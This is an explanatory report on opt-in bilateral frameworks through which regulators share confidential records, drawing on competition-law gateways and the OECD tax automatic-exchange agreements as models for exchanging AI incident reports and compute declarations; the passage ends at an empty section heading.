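# Opt-in bilateral arrangements for sharing sensitive safety data among regulators

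## What regulators share across borders, and the forms their agreements take

Regulators hold records that companies keep from the public and from each other, such as tax files, reports of a medicine's side effects and auditors' working papers. Many of those companies operate in several countries, so a regulator abroad may need the same records. One way to supply them is an opt-in bilateral arrangement, in which many authorities sign a common text but each names the partners it will exchange with, attaches its own conditions on confidentiality and personal data, and can suspend a partner. Tax authorities already exchange records this way. Governments now also collect records about advanced AI, chiefly reports of incidents and statements of computing resources. Regulators abroad may need these too, because the companies that train the largest models serve customers in many countries and answer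 to a different authority in each.

### Why a regulator cannot simply forward a report

The obstacle to sharing is usually the regulator's own law. In the UK, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices mergers and cartels. Section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002 bars it from disclosing what it has learned about a person or business through its work, unless another section of the Act permits it. Lawyers call such a permission an information gateway.

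The Department for Business and Trade's *International cooperation on competition and consumer law enforcement* (2025) describes the legal gateways through which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may send information to foreign authorities. Section 243A allows a transfer that helps both authorities do their work, and section 243B allows one that helps only the foreign authority. In either case a minister may block the transfer on the ground that the UK or a third country is a better place to investigate or bring proceedings. Section 243C covers transfers under a cooperation arrangement that the minister has already approved, and the minister cannot block these individually. To be approved, the arrangement must provide for reciprocal help, and the minister must find that the other country protects confidential information and the right not to incriminate oneself to a standard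 substantially similar to the UK's. The minister also considers whether the arrangement limits reuse and onward disclosure. The arrangement need not be legally binding between the two authorities, but once approved it has legal effect in the UK because it opens the section 243C gateway.

According to the OECD case study *Co-operation in competition law enforcement*, most national laws do not let a competition authority give a foreign counterpart confidential material from its investigation files, or use its powers to gather evidence for that counterpart. Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the UK allow some transfers without the company's consent. The United States and Ireland have laws that let their authorities make agreements for such transfers. Elsewhere, the authority has to ask the company for a waiver, and waivers have become the most common way to share confidential information.

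Waivers work well in merger reviews, where the company wants a quick and consistent answer from every authority, but less well in cartel cases, where cooperation between authorities may lead to a second fine. An AI developer that has just reported a serious failure is probably more like a cartel suspect than a merging firm, so a scheme for sharing AI incident reports could not rely on consent alone.

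Legislators imposed this secrecy because companies hand over more when they trust that the material will stay with the authority that receives it. Authorities depend on that trust, especially in leniency programmes, where a cartel member confesses in return for a lighter penalty. If a file is sent abroad, the receiving country's rules on access to files may also allow competitors or claimants suing for damages to obtain it.

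### The basic terms

A competent authority is the public body that a country names to send and receive information under an agreement. A confidentiality duty legally requires that body not to disclose what it has collected. The duty commonly protects trade secrets, which have commercial value because competitors do not know them, and personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Countries differ in what they treat as confidential. The OECD found that some competition authorities treat everything they gather in an investigation as confidential, while others ask whether disclosure would harm the business that supplied it. The second test takes longer to apply, and an official who is unsure of the answer has a motive to send nothing.

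Purpose limitation means that a recipient may use information only for the purposes it has agreed with the sender. Reciprocity means that each side gives roughly the kind of help it expects to get. Classification means that a government marks information whose disclosure would harm national security, and the law limits who may see it.

Two kinds of AI record matter here. An AI incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI model or system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A compute declaration is a statement to an authority of the computing resources someone owns, rents out or uses to train AI models. Training computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Unlike an incident report, a compute declaration describes an ongoing situation, so an authority could ask for one when nothing has gone wrong.

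### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, terms that people in AI policy often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions, generally without a particular event to prompt it, and depends on trust, since participants stop contributing once they fear a penalty or a lawsuit. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a defined threshold. The information goes only from the company to a designated authority, usually because a law or an order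 requires it, although a company can also report voluntarily.

The Forum's own scheme belongs to the first kind. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is a private contract between companies with a purpose limitation, under which recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

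The Forum also advises governments to keep mandatory triggers narrow, to leave near misses largely to voluntary channels, and not to let participation in a sharing scheme create a duty to report. Readers should weigh this advice knowing that the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. A regulator that never hears of near misses loses its early warnings. The distinction between mandatory and voluntary reporting is useful even to readers who reject the advice.

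An authority that receives an incident report may then pass it to an authority in another country. This step combines compulsory and voluntary disclosure. The company may have been required to file the report, so the authority holds it under a confidentiality duty, but the authority can usually choose whether to send it on. A developer that briefs an authority voluntarily may say less next time if it learns that its remarks went to five other governments. An agreement between authorities therefore has to specify which kind of material it covers.

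### Four forms of agreement

Governments have written such agreements in four main ways. The most demanding is a treaty, or a law with similar force, that requires every party to exchange information with every other. Competition authorities in the European Union work under something close to this. An EU regulation created the European Competition Network, in which national authorities apply the same competition rules. Each is expected to tell the others when it takes its first formal step in an investigation and to make relevant information available to them, and none chooses which members it shares with. The arrangement depends on a shared body of law and on the European Commission, which can take a case away from a national authority if the members reach deadlock. Few other groups of countries have such a body of law or a comparable institution.

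The one-off bilateral memorandum is at the other end. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding, that two authorities can tailor to their own laws. The UK and Canadian competition authorities signed one, the *Arrangement Between Commissioner of Competition of Canada and the Competition and Markets Authority* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2025), in London on 27 February 2025. An authority requests information in writing, states its purpose, and may use the information only for that purpose. The sender may forbid onward disclosure, except where the recipient's national law compels it. Each side keeps its own statutory definition of personal data. Either can refuse a request that would strain its resources or harm its significant interests, and can leave on 60 days' notice.

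Two governments can also make a binding treaty, though this does not by itself give regulators access to each other's files. The UK and the EU signed one on competition enforcement on 25 February 2026. *EU, UK sign agreement to cooperate in competition enforcement* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, reported that both sides still had to ratify the treaty and that any sharing of information would require the companies' consent.

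Between these extremes, a group of authorities can draft a model text and let each pair decide whether to adopt it and with what changes. Nothing in the model applies until two authorities negotiate and sign their own version.

The fourth form is the framework agreement, a common text that many authorities sign but that takes effect only between pairs that have chosen each other. After signing, an authority files a notification, a formal statement of its laws, its conditions or the partners it accepts. When two authorities have each listed the other, the agreement takes effect between them without further drafting or signing. This step is called activation, and it creates an exchange relationship, which may run in one direction or both. A model text also gives many authorities the same wording, but a pair using one must still negotiate its agreement.

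### The competition framework of 2020

Six competition authorities from five countries tried the model-text approach in September 2020, when they signed the US Department of Justice's *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities*. The department signed alongside the US Federal Trade Commission and the authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The framework consists of a memorandum, which took effect when the last authority signed, and an annexed Model Agreement, which did not take effect.

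The authorities could have done most of what the memorandum covers without it. They intend to exchange experience and training, second officials to one another and set up working groups. On live cases, they may coordinate their steps, arrange voluntary interviews with witnesses, and share confidential material where existing law or a company's waiver permits it. The memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations. A participant can leave at any time but is expected to give 60 days' notice, and the group intends to review the text every five years.

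The Model Agreement goes much further and states most of its terms as obligations. An authority that signed a version of it would, as far as its law allowed, compel witnesses to testify, obtain documents and carry out searches at a partner's request. It would do its best to send a first reply within 14 days, with an indication of timing and, if possible, of whether it could help. It could refuse if it lacked the resources or if the request conflicted with its law or other important interests, but it would have to consult the partner first and explain any refusal.

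The recipient may use the information only for the investigation and purpose named in its request, unless the sender consents to its use in another investigation or under another kind of law. The recipient must give 14 days' notice before disclosing the material in court, unless a court order makes that impossible. If information leaks, the recipient must report it at once, and the sender may end the agreement immediately instead of waiting the usual 60 days. The duties of confidentiality continue after the agreement ends.

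According to the OECD, the model agreement was not made binding on all six authorities because their legal powers differ, and only some of them can obtain a search warrant on behalf of a counterpart. A standard form let each pair trim the commitments to what its laws allowed while keeping a public benchmark. The OECD also describes the signatories as having agreed to adopt the model among themselves in as close a form as possible, but the text they signed is looser. Under section 4.4, they "may refer" to the model as a potential basis for negotiation, and no clause sets a date for negotiations to start.

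At the signing, the US Department of Justice expected the model to become the template for a series of bilateral agreements. No such series has appeared. *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements*, the department's public list, contained no later agreement with any of the other four countries as of June 2026, though US agreements account for only four of the ten possible pairs. Canada and the UK signed a new arrangement in 2025, but it does not cite the model, excludes criminal enforcement and covers only information an authority already has. Canada's Competition Bureau (2025) counted it as its second memorandum with the UK, after the framework, so the two countries cannot have adopted the model in between. The UK's arrangements with Australia and New Zealand are also only memoranda, according to the law firm Steptoe.

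Evidence on the three pairs among Australia, Canada and New Zealand is thinner. Canada and New Zealand had already concluded an agreement of the deeper kind in 2016, as Australia and the United States had in 1999, and the authorities were on good informal terms throughout, so they may have felt little need for the model. Yet these countries have similar legal systems and a long history of cooperation, and agreeing on a good text was not enough to make them use it.

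### The arithmetic of pairs

Ten pairs are few enough to negotiate one at a time, but the number grows quickly as more authorities join. Each of *n* authorities can pair with *n* − 1 others, and each pair involves two authorities, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Thirty authorities form 435 pairs, and a 31st would add 30 more.

| Form of agreement | Texts to negotiate among 30 authorities | How two authorities become linked |
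|---|---|---|
| Treaty binding all to exchange with all | 1 | Both become parties |
| One-off bilateral memoranda | Up to 435 | They write and sign their own text |
| Model text | 1 model, then up to 435 adapted versions | They negotiate and sign a version |
| Framework agreement | 1 | Each lists the other |

Competition authorities have mostly made agreements in pairs. The OECD counted 206 bilateral competition agreements in 2021, up from 87 a decade earlier. Linking every pair among just 21 authorities would take 210.

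For 30 authorities, a framework agreement replaces up to 435 negotiations with one negotiation and 30 lists of partners. A cautious authority can sign early and list only two or three others, whereas a treaty binding every member to all the others would have kept it out. The framework reduces drafting, but each authority still has the harder task of deciding, for each of the other 29, whether that country's laws and offices will protect what it sends. That makes 870 separate decisions, unless the authorities find a way to share the work of checking one another.

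## How tax authorities choose their exchange partners

Tax authorities have had a framework agreement since October 2014, when 51 countries and territories first signed it, according to International Tax Review's *Multilateral agreement on automatic exchange of information signed in Berlin*. The OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, the text they signed, addresses the problem that a person who banks abroad can leave the interest off a tax return at home, where the tax authority has no power over the foreign bank. The authority in the bank's country collects the account details and sends them every year to the authority where the customer lives. Tax officials call this automatic exchange because no request is needed.

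People can hold and transfer crypto-assets such as Bitcoin without using a bank, which left a gap in tax reporting. In April 2021, the G20 group of large economies asked the OECD to design a reporting system for these assets, according to a government report to Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly (2025). The OECD produced the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and a second agreement to go with it, the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Information*.

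The OECD's web page *Automatic Exchange of Information* lists the active relationships under five agreements of this kind. They cover bank data, crypto-asset data, the country-by-country reports of multinational groups, the income of sellers on digital platforms, and a global minimum tax. Each agreement has its own signatories and partner lists, so a country can choose to exchange bank data with a partner but not crypto-asset data.

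### Three layers of law

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988) permits tax authorities to exchange records that secrecy laws protect, which an agreement between tax officials could not do by itself. The Council of Europe and the OECD opened the treaty to their members and, after amending it in 2010, to other countries. Article 4 obliges the parties to exchange any information foreseeably relevant to enforcing their tax laws. Article 6 provides for automatic exchange, but only between two or more parties that have agreed on the categories of cases and the procedure. Article 22 sets secrecy and use rules for everything the parties exchange.

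Article 6 leaves the details to the competent authority agreements. Under the 2014 text, an authority sends each account holder's name, address, tax number, and date and place of birth, along with the account number, the name of the bank, the year-end balance and the income paid into the account. Under the crypto-asset text, the authority does not send a balance. For each type of crypto-asset, it sends the total value, the number of units and, for most entries, the number of transactions. It reports purchases and sales for ordinary money separately from swaps between crypto-assets and from transfers in and out. Under both texts, the authority has nine months after the end of the calendar year to send the data.

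Domestic law has to require companies to report, because neither the convention nor the agreements can. According to Mondaq's *The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework And Its Implications For The Cayman Islands*, Cayman regulations that came into force on 1 January 2026 require crypto firms to report to the local tax authority, with a first deadline of 30 June 2027. If those reports cover 2026, the nine-month limit gives the authority until the end of September 2027 to pass them on, three months after the firms' deadline. In Belize, a single statute, the National Assembly of Belize's *Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters (Amendment) Act 2017*, gives effect to the convention's obligations on automatic exchange, the 2014 agreement, and the Common Reporting Standard, the OECD's rules on what banks must collect.

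Exchange fails if any layer is missing. An authority could sign the 2014 agreement before its country had joined the convention, but the agreement could not take effect until the convention did. Under both texts, an authority owes data for a given year only if both countries had reporting laws in force for that year. Two authorities with an active relationship may therefore exchange no data.

### The seven notifications

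Signing commits an authority to very little at first. It signs a short declaration with the agreement attached and must then file seven notifications with the secretariat, a team of OECD staff that supports the convention. The 2014 agreement requires six. The table lists the seven notifications in Section 7(1) of the crypto-asset agreement and compares them with those in the 2014 agreement.

| Paragraph | What the authority states | Difference from the 2014 agreement | Who can read it |
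|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its country has the necessary reporting laws, and the dates from which they apply | Covers crypto firms, not banks | Everyone |
| (b) | Whether it will send data without receiving any | None | Everyone |
| (c) | A request to use the data for certain additional taxes | New | Signatories, on written request |
| (d) | Any alternative method of transmission and encryption | The 2014 text has no default method | Signatories, on written request |
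| (e) | Any safeguards it requires for personal data | In 2014, only signatories could read these | Everyone |
| (f) | Its confidentiality and data security meet the required standards | In 2014, it had to attach a completed questionnaire | Signatories, on written request |
| (g) | The countries and territories it accepts as partners | None | Signatories, on written request |

The convention lets a country decline to help others with a category of tax that it does not list for itself, such as inheritance tax. A country that does so may not use information it receives from others for taxes in that category. Paragraph (c) lets it ask a partner to lift this restriction, but the partner may consent only if its own law would allow the same use.

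The safeguards in paragraph (e) are conditions that the sender's own law requires it to place on personal data. Publishing them is one of the more useful changes in the later text, because a taxpayer or crypto firm can now look up the conditions under which data will leave the country.

Paragraph (f) carries the most risk for a sender because it requires a declaration that the secretariat has no power under the agreement to reject. The 2014 version included a questionnaire, which an authority filled in once and every other signatory could ask to read. This saved signatories from each sending their own questions, although each still had to judge the answers for itself. The crypto-asset agreement requires only the confirmation, so an authority that wants evidence has to obtain it some other way.

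### Activation among four authorities

Under Section 7(2), the crypto-asset agreement takes effect between two authorities on the day the second of them has filed its notifications, provided each has listed the other.

Suppose that four authorities, A, B, C and D, have signed, forming six pairs. A lists B, C and D. B lists A and C. C lists only A, and D lists no one.

| Pair | First lists second | Second lists first | Agreement in effect |
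|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | Yes | No | No |
| B and C | Yes | No | No |
| B and D | No | No | No |
| C and D | No | No | No |

Only two of the six pairs are active, A with B and A with C. B has already listed C, so if C later adds B to its list, their relationship begins on the day C notifies the secretariat, and B does not need to act.

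B cannot get round C's refusal by asking A for C's data. Article 22 of the Council of Europe convention allows A to pass that data to another party to the convention only if C has agreed beforehand. Without this rule, anything C sent to A could reach everyone on A's list, including authorities C had refused.

The secretariat has to publish the two active pairs but does not publish the lists themselves, so the public would not learn that A had listed D, or B had listed C, without being listed in return. Other signatories can find out by asking in writing. Keeping the lists unpublished probably makes it easier to decline a partner, since a refusal need not become a public dispute.

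Now suppose that a fifth authority, E, joins as a non-reciprocal member, one that sends data but receives none. The OECD's commentary gives the example of a country without an income tax, which would have no use for the data. E lists A and B, and both list E. The data then flow as follows:

- A and B send to each other.
- A and C send to each other.
- E sends to A and to B, and receives nothing from either.

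E's links with A and B bring the number of active pairs to four, but there are only six flows of data instead of eight because E only sends data. A and B still have to list E, even though they will only receive, because activation always requires both sides. E's status applies to all its partners, so it cannot receive from A and refuse to receive from B. In these two relationships, the checks E makes on A and B are the ones that matter, since only E's data are at risk.

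D remains a signatory even though it has no partners. The secretariat tells it when a new authority signs, and it can ask to see the others' notifications. Amending the crypto-asset agreement requires the written consent of all competent authorities, and the agreement's definition of that term does not exclude an authority without partners. On a literal reading, D could therefore block an amendment to that agreement, but not to the 2014 agreement, which requires consent only from authorities that have it in effect.

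### How free the choice is

In its explanation of the 2014 agreement, the OECD wrote that a signatory "always maintains control over its exchange partners". The agreement sets no minimum number of partners and does not require an authority to give reasons for leaving another off its list. The wider standard is less permissive. According to a consultation document from the Swiss Federal Council, Switzerland's government, each participating country is expected to add every "interested appropriate partner", meaning one that wants to exchange and meets the OECD's conditions. In its letter opening the consultation, the Council put this more strongly, saying that a suitable partner can demand exchange from any other participating state and that Switzerland would have to extend its network accordingly.

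Switzerland had commercial reasons to accept this. It was already exchanging bank data with 113 partners, and its government argued that adding more would keep conditions equal between competing financial centres. Centres that could refuse to exchange might attract the customers who most wanted to avoid reporting.

Under this expectation, each country still judges whether a partner meets the conditions and when to start exchanging data. The Swiss government proposed exchanging bank data with eight more states from 2027. The Swiss Federal Assembly's draft decree, *Einführung des automatischen Informationsaustauschs über Finanzkonten mit weiteren Partnerstaaten ab 2027*, would have authorised the government to add the eight to its list under Section 7(1)(f) of the 2014 agreement, provided they met the OECD's conditions. A change in Swiss law then moved the power to name partners from parliament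 to the government. In November 2026 the government approved two of the eight, Armenia and Rwanda, with exchange to begin in 2028, according to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026).

Armenia signed the agreement in January 2024 and intended to make its first exchanges by September 2025, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025). Its first exchange with Switzerland will come about four years after it signed.

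Switzerland has been more selective with crypto-assets. In June 2025 the government asked parliament to approve 74 partner states, with the first exchange planned for 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts dispatch approving the list of 74 partner states* (2025). Bluewin's *Confederation publishes list of countries for crypto exchange* (2025) reported that the list left out the United States, China and Saudi Arabia. The Block reported that in November 2026 the government approved 57 potential partners for exchange from 2028. The government will first check each partner's confidentiality, data security and compliance with the OECD framework.

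An earlier explanatory report from the Swiss Federal Council gives the reasoning for this two-stage approach. The government proposed to make it possible to exchange crypto-asset data with all its existing partners for bank data, but to activate the exchange only with those that were interested and met every condition by the starting date. Political approval could then cover many countries at once, and officials could examine each partner closer to the time before deciding whether to send data.

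### Sending the data

Once two authorities, A and B, have an active relationship, the same cycle repeats each year. When a resident of A's country trades through a crypto firm in B's country, the firm identifies the customer's country of residence and reports the year's transactions to B. B sorts its reports by country of residence and sends A the file on A's residents. A can then compare the file with their tax returns.

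Every authority uses the same schema, a fixed layout that specifies which item goes in which field. The 2014 agreement requires a schema written in XML, a standard format for structured data. Without a shared schema, an authority with 50 partners might have to process 50 kinds of file, and a common agreement would save much less work.

In 2014 the signatories committed only to working towards one or more common methods of transmission, including encryption standards. The later crypto-asset agreement names the OECD's Common Transmission System and requires authorities to follow that system's rules on encryption and file preparation. An authority can use another method if it has specified one under paragraph (d).

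If the receiving authority has reason to believe that a firm has reported wrongly or not at all, Section 4 requires it to tell the sending authority, which must then use all appropriate measures under its own law to fix the problem. The receiving authority depends on the sender to act because it has no authority over the firm in the sender's country.

### Breaches, suspension and termination

Under Section 5(2), an authority must notify the secretariat immediately of any breach of confidentiality or failure of safeguards, and of any penalties and remedies that follow. The secretariat then informs that authority's active partners. If someone stole files from B in the example above, the secretariat would alert A and E, but only after B discovered the theft and admitted to it. It would have no duty to alert C, which has never sent B anything.

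Section 7(5) allows an authority to suspend exchange immediately by notifying the other authority in writing of its determination that there is, or has been, significant non-compliance with the agreement. The suspending authority may ask for consultations, but it does not have to do so or prove its case to a third party. The clause sets no time limit and does not specify how a suspension ends.

Significant non-compliance includes breaking the confidentiality rules and failing to send timely or adequate information. Suspension therefore protects a sender whose data are at risk and gives some leverage to a recipient that is getting poor data. The 2014 agreement also lists exempting certain institutions or accounts in a way that defeats the purpose of the reporting standard.

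An authority that no longer wants to exchange has to terminate, which requires no reason but takes longer. Under Section 7(6), it can end all participation or only its relationship with a single partner. Termination takes effect on the first day of the month after a 12-month notice period ends, so notice given on 10 March 2027 would take effect on 1 April 2028. Unlike the 2014 text, the crypto-asset text adds "unless specified otherwise by the Competent Authority", which appears to let the departing authority choose a different date.

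An authority that leaves an exchange arrangement must still keep the data it already holds confidential under the terms of the convention. Even a country that withdraws from the convention itself remains bound by Article 22 for as long as it keeps any information obtained under the convention.

### When the common text changes

Partner choice also lets signatories adopt a revised standard at different times. The OECD updated the Common Reporting Standard in 2023 and drafted the *Addendum to the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* to add the new items of information. Authorities have to sign the addendum separately, and it applies only among those that have signed it.

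According to the OECD's commentary, a country that needs longer than others to change its laws can ask its partners to accept data collected under the old rules for a specified transitional period. A partner agrees by updating its list. If the partner does not agree, or if the period runs out, it may stop sending data, suspend the relationship or end it. In the example, A could adopt the update and give C two more years while refusing the same to B. This flexibility means A's staff have to keep track of which rules each partner is following, but a treaty that bound every member to the same text would need some other way to deal with latecomers.

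### How far each country keeps its own rules

Under the texts, each member keeps its own rules only in part. A country chooses its partners and can attach safeguards to the personal data it sends. Article 21 of the Council of Europe convention also protects it from having to act against its own laws or supply information that would reveal a trade secret.

But the safeguards may cover only personal data, and only to the extent that the sender's domestic law requires them and they are needed for the necessary level of protection. A sender cannot use the clause to attach conditions to commercially sensitive material and can only withhold it under Article 21. This limit would matter if governments copied the wording for AI incident reports, which may contain more trade secrets than personal data.

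Article 22 gives recipients even less freedom. They must keep the information secret and protect it as they would information obtained under their own law. Even if that law allows wider disclosure, they may disclose the information only to people and bodies concerned with tax, including courts and those who oversee the tax authorities, and these people and bodies may use it only for tax purposes. Any other use requires that the sender's law permit the same use and that the sender's authority consent.

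No member can opt out of these rules. Article 30 lists the only reservations a country may make, whether when it joins or later, and none of them concerns secrecy. A country could not, for example, join on the condition that its police may search the data for evidence of unrelated crimes. The rules are a minimum, and the sender can add further protection for personal data.

Under this minimum, the limits on purpose and disclosure are the same for every country, but the duty to protect foreign data like domestic data provides only as much security as the recipient's own law and practice. Article 22 also permits the tax authorities and courts that receive information to disclose it in public court proceedings about tax. It does so "notwithstanding" the paragraph that contains the sender's safeguards, so on a literal reading those safeguards could not prevent disclosure in court. A sender that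 finds this unacceptable has to leave the recipient country off its list.

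## How the tax exchange has worked in practice

Any signatory may leave any other off its list, but most jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own tax authorities) that exchange bank data now send it to most of the others. The OECD (2025) counted 116 jurisdictions that had started exchanging and 13 more that had promised to start by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. The head of Greece's tax authority was still quoting those totals in October 2026, according to a Greek news report (Dnews, *Πιτσιλής*, 2026).

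More recent regional figures come from the tax news service Regfollower, which reported that in 2025 tax authorities in 15 Asian jurisdictions received information on 76 million foreign accounts holding €4.1 trillion. For ten Latin American countries, it reported just over 5 million accounts holding €463 billion.

### Counting the relationships

The number of active relationships is harder to determine because the OECD does not say what counts as one. The OECD's *Activated exchange relationships for CRS information* put the total at over 5,400 in March 2024, among more than 120 jurisdictions. The page lists relationships by sender and receiver, so the total could be a count of one-way links.

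The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) gives how many partners each jurisdiction sent data to each year. Those numbers add up to about 8,500 one-way links in 2024 and 8,700 in 2025. The earlier total therefore almost certainly counts pairs of jurisdictions, most of which send data in both directions.

On that reading, about three-quarters of the possible pairs were active in 2024, since 120 jurisdictions can form 7,140 pairs. The share cannot reach 100%, because jurisdictions that only send data do not exchange it with each other. In 2025, 111 jurisdictions sent data to an average of 79 partners each, and none sent to more than 90. These counts include partners for which the law was in place but the banks had no accounts to report.

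### How peer review limits the choice

No tax authority could have inspected dozens of foreign tax offices by itself. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has 172 member jurisdictions, does much of that work for all of them. Its assessors examine a country's confidentiality rules and data security before the country receives any data, and again after data has started to arrive. A country with serious weaknesses must fix them before it can receive data or keep receiving it. Senders therefore don't have to rely only on the recipient's own declaration that its safeguards are adequate.

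The assessment also makes it harder to refuse a partner. Members have been expected to exchange with every suitable partner since 2014, when around 100 jurisdictions committed to doing so. Once a country passes the assessment, other authorities cannot plausibly cite weak security as the reason for leaving it off their partner lists. The OECD also publishes how many partners each member has every year, so an unusually short list attracts attention.

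The Forum reviews whether members send useful data as well as whether they protect it. Its reviewers found the legal framework in place, or in place but needing improvement, in 114 of 118 jurisdictions, according to the OECD. Results were weaker in practice, where the reviewers had assessed 108 jurisdictions by the end of 2025 and rated 68 as on track, 19 as partially compliant and 21 as non-compliant. A second round is under way, and the reviewers had 20 draft reports to discuss at their October 2026 meeting in Athens.

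A country cannot always avoid this pressure by declining to volunteer. The Forum identifies jurisdictions that would gain an unfair advantage by staying out and expects them to join by a set date. In 2025 it added Morocco to that group, with a deadline of 2028. Members are normally expected to begin exchanges under the 2023 revision of the standard in 2027, but the Forum allows up to three more years for those that need time to change their laws. In early monitoring, 84 of 124 jurisdictions planned to start in 2027 and the other 40 planned to use the extra time.

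None of this compels members to exchange data. Trinidad and Tobago promised to start in 2018 and had still not done so in 2025. Members also have considerable control over timing. Rwanda sent data to 49 partners in 2025, three years before its exchange with Switzerland is due to begin. When Switzerland consulted on adding Rwanda and others, its cantons (regional governments) gave their support on the condition that each new partner be verified before any exchange, The Block reported, so the Forum's approval alone was not enough for them.

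### The Bulgarian breach

The most serious test of these safeguards came in Bulgaria. On 15 July 2019, news organisations received a large amount of data stolen from the country's tax authority, the National Revenue Agency. According to Tax Notes, the agency found that hackers had entered about 3% of its databases and exposed information on around 4 million living and 1.1 million dead citizens.

Bulgaria then confirmed that the stolen files included bank data it had exchanged with other countries. On 7 August, Canada's tax authority announced that the leak had affected a small number of Canadians with accounts in Bulgaria and Bulgarians with accounts in Canada. The acting head of the Global Forum told Tax Notes that this was the first breach of data exchanged under the Common Reporting Standard.

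The Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach and sent a team of security experts there. The OECD (2019) announced that no jurisdiction had to send data to Bulgaria until the experts had completed a satisfactory review and Bulgaria had fixed the weaknesses they found. The agreement lets each authority decide whether to suspend exchanges, and some acted on their own. Belgium immediately stopped all automatic exchange with Bulgaria, and Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and value added tax data.

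Switzerland took longer because its law required the government to approve a suspension formally. The government did so on 20 September, ten days before the annual deadline for sending data, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). The Swiss tax authority then withheld the 2018 account data. Angeloni's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria* (2019) reported that exchange would resume once Bulgaria had taken corrective measures and the Global Forum had validated them. Switzerland's exchange with Bulgaria rested on a separate Swiss–EU agreement, not on the framework agreement, but Switzerland still relied on the Forum's judgement.

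The suspension protected data going into Bulgaria. Bulgaria seems to have kept sending data to other countries, since the OECD's figures show it sending to 65 partners in 2019 and 71 in 2020.

The OECD set conditions for resuming exchange but did not set a date. Exchange had evidently resumed by the Forum's 2022 peer review. In that review, the OECD reported that Bulgaria's partners had raised no concerns about how it received data, and found that Bulgaria fully met expectations on this point.

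The response was quick, but it is hard to learn much from the case about the duty to report a breach to the secretariat. The theft became public because someone gave the files to the press, so Bulgaria could not have kept it quiet. Every country had to pass an initial assessment by the Forum before it could receive data, but this did not prevent the breach. The Forum acknowledged that no process could remove the risk entirely. John Harrington, a tax lawyer quoted by Tax Notes, thought the more important question was whether governments were collecting and sending too much data. He argued that tax authorities ask for as much as possible to find a few evaders, and end up storing a great deal that is useful only to hackers.

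Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 but to none in 2025, because it had suspended its own exchanges while it reviewed its confidentiality arrangements.

### The "dating game" objection

Before exchanges began, critics worried more about who would be left out than about leaks. In 2016 the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, compared this mutual choice of partners to a dating game. By then 85 jurisdictions had signed, so each had 84 possible partners. The best-connected countries had 46 matches, and for EU members, 27 matches came from exchange within the EU. Argentina had offered to exchange with every other signatory but had 33 matches. Switzerland, which had said it would begin with countries with which it had close economic and political ties, had 29.

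The group also objected to the rule that a country could receive data only if it could send data of the same quality. This shut out poorer countries whose tax authorities lacked the necessary systems, and the group wanted a grace period in which they could receive data before they had to send it. It also wanted the OECD to publish the partner lists, so that outsiders could tell whether a country had refused a partner or had not yet filed its list. The group conceded that some countries might not have filed yet, which made its early counts a weak guide to the final network.

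Before the group complained about partner choice, critics had already challenged its evidence about poorer countries. The Conversation's *Tax justice campaigners should stop picking on the OECD*, published in 2014, replied to a report by the group claiming that developing countries were eager to join. The claim rested on eight replies to a questionnaire sent to 37 countries. Three respondents were speaking only for themselves, and only one, from Uganda, came from a low-income country. The article argued that most low-income countries did not yet have the software or trained staff to take part, and that richer countries should help pay for both. It also favoured letting some of them receive data before they could send any, a position close to the group's.

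The OECD's later figures do address it. They show how many partners each jurisdiction sent bank data to:

| Sender | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56 | 76 | 85 |
| Switzerland | 36 | 72 | 83 |
| Singapore | 50 | 70 | 86 |
| The Bahamas | 36 | 60 | 66 |
| Nigeria | Not yet exchanging | 63 | 81 |
| Rwanda | Not yet exchanging | Not yet exchanging | 49 |
| Uganda | Not yet exchanging | Not yet exchanging | 39 |

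The Tax Justice Network had accused Singapore and the Bahamas of preferring one-off bilateral agreements in order to keep their networks small. By March 2026, however, the Bahamas had active relationships with 73 jurisdictions, including Argentina, according to Orbitax's *Bahamas Updates CRS Activation List* (2026).

Developing countries have joined in large numbers, though often late. The OECD (2026) counted 54 of them among the 129 jurisdictions committed to exchanging bank data, and 41 had started. Regfollower (2026) reported that they have received information on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion.

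So the network was half empty in 2016 because it was still being built, but poorer countries did join later. Uganda first exchanged data in 2025, eight years after the earliest participants. Another 43 members of the Global Forum have not committed to exchanging data. Most are probably developing countries without a financial centre, since the Forum let those countries choose their own timetable and asked nearly everyone else to commit. The cost of building a system that can send data as well as receive it now seems to hold them back more than rejection by richer partners does. The Forum has put money and staff into this problem, and in 2025 it gave intensive support to 88 developing countries. Refusals may still play some part, but they cannot be counted because the lists are unpublished.

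### What happened to offshore deposits

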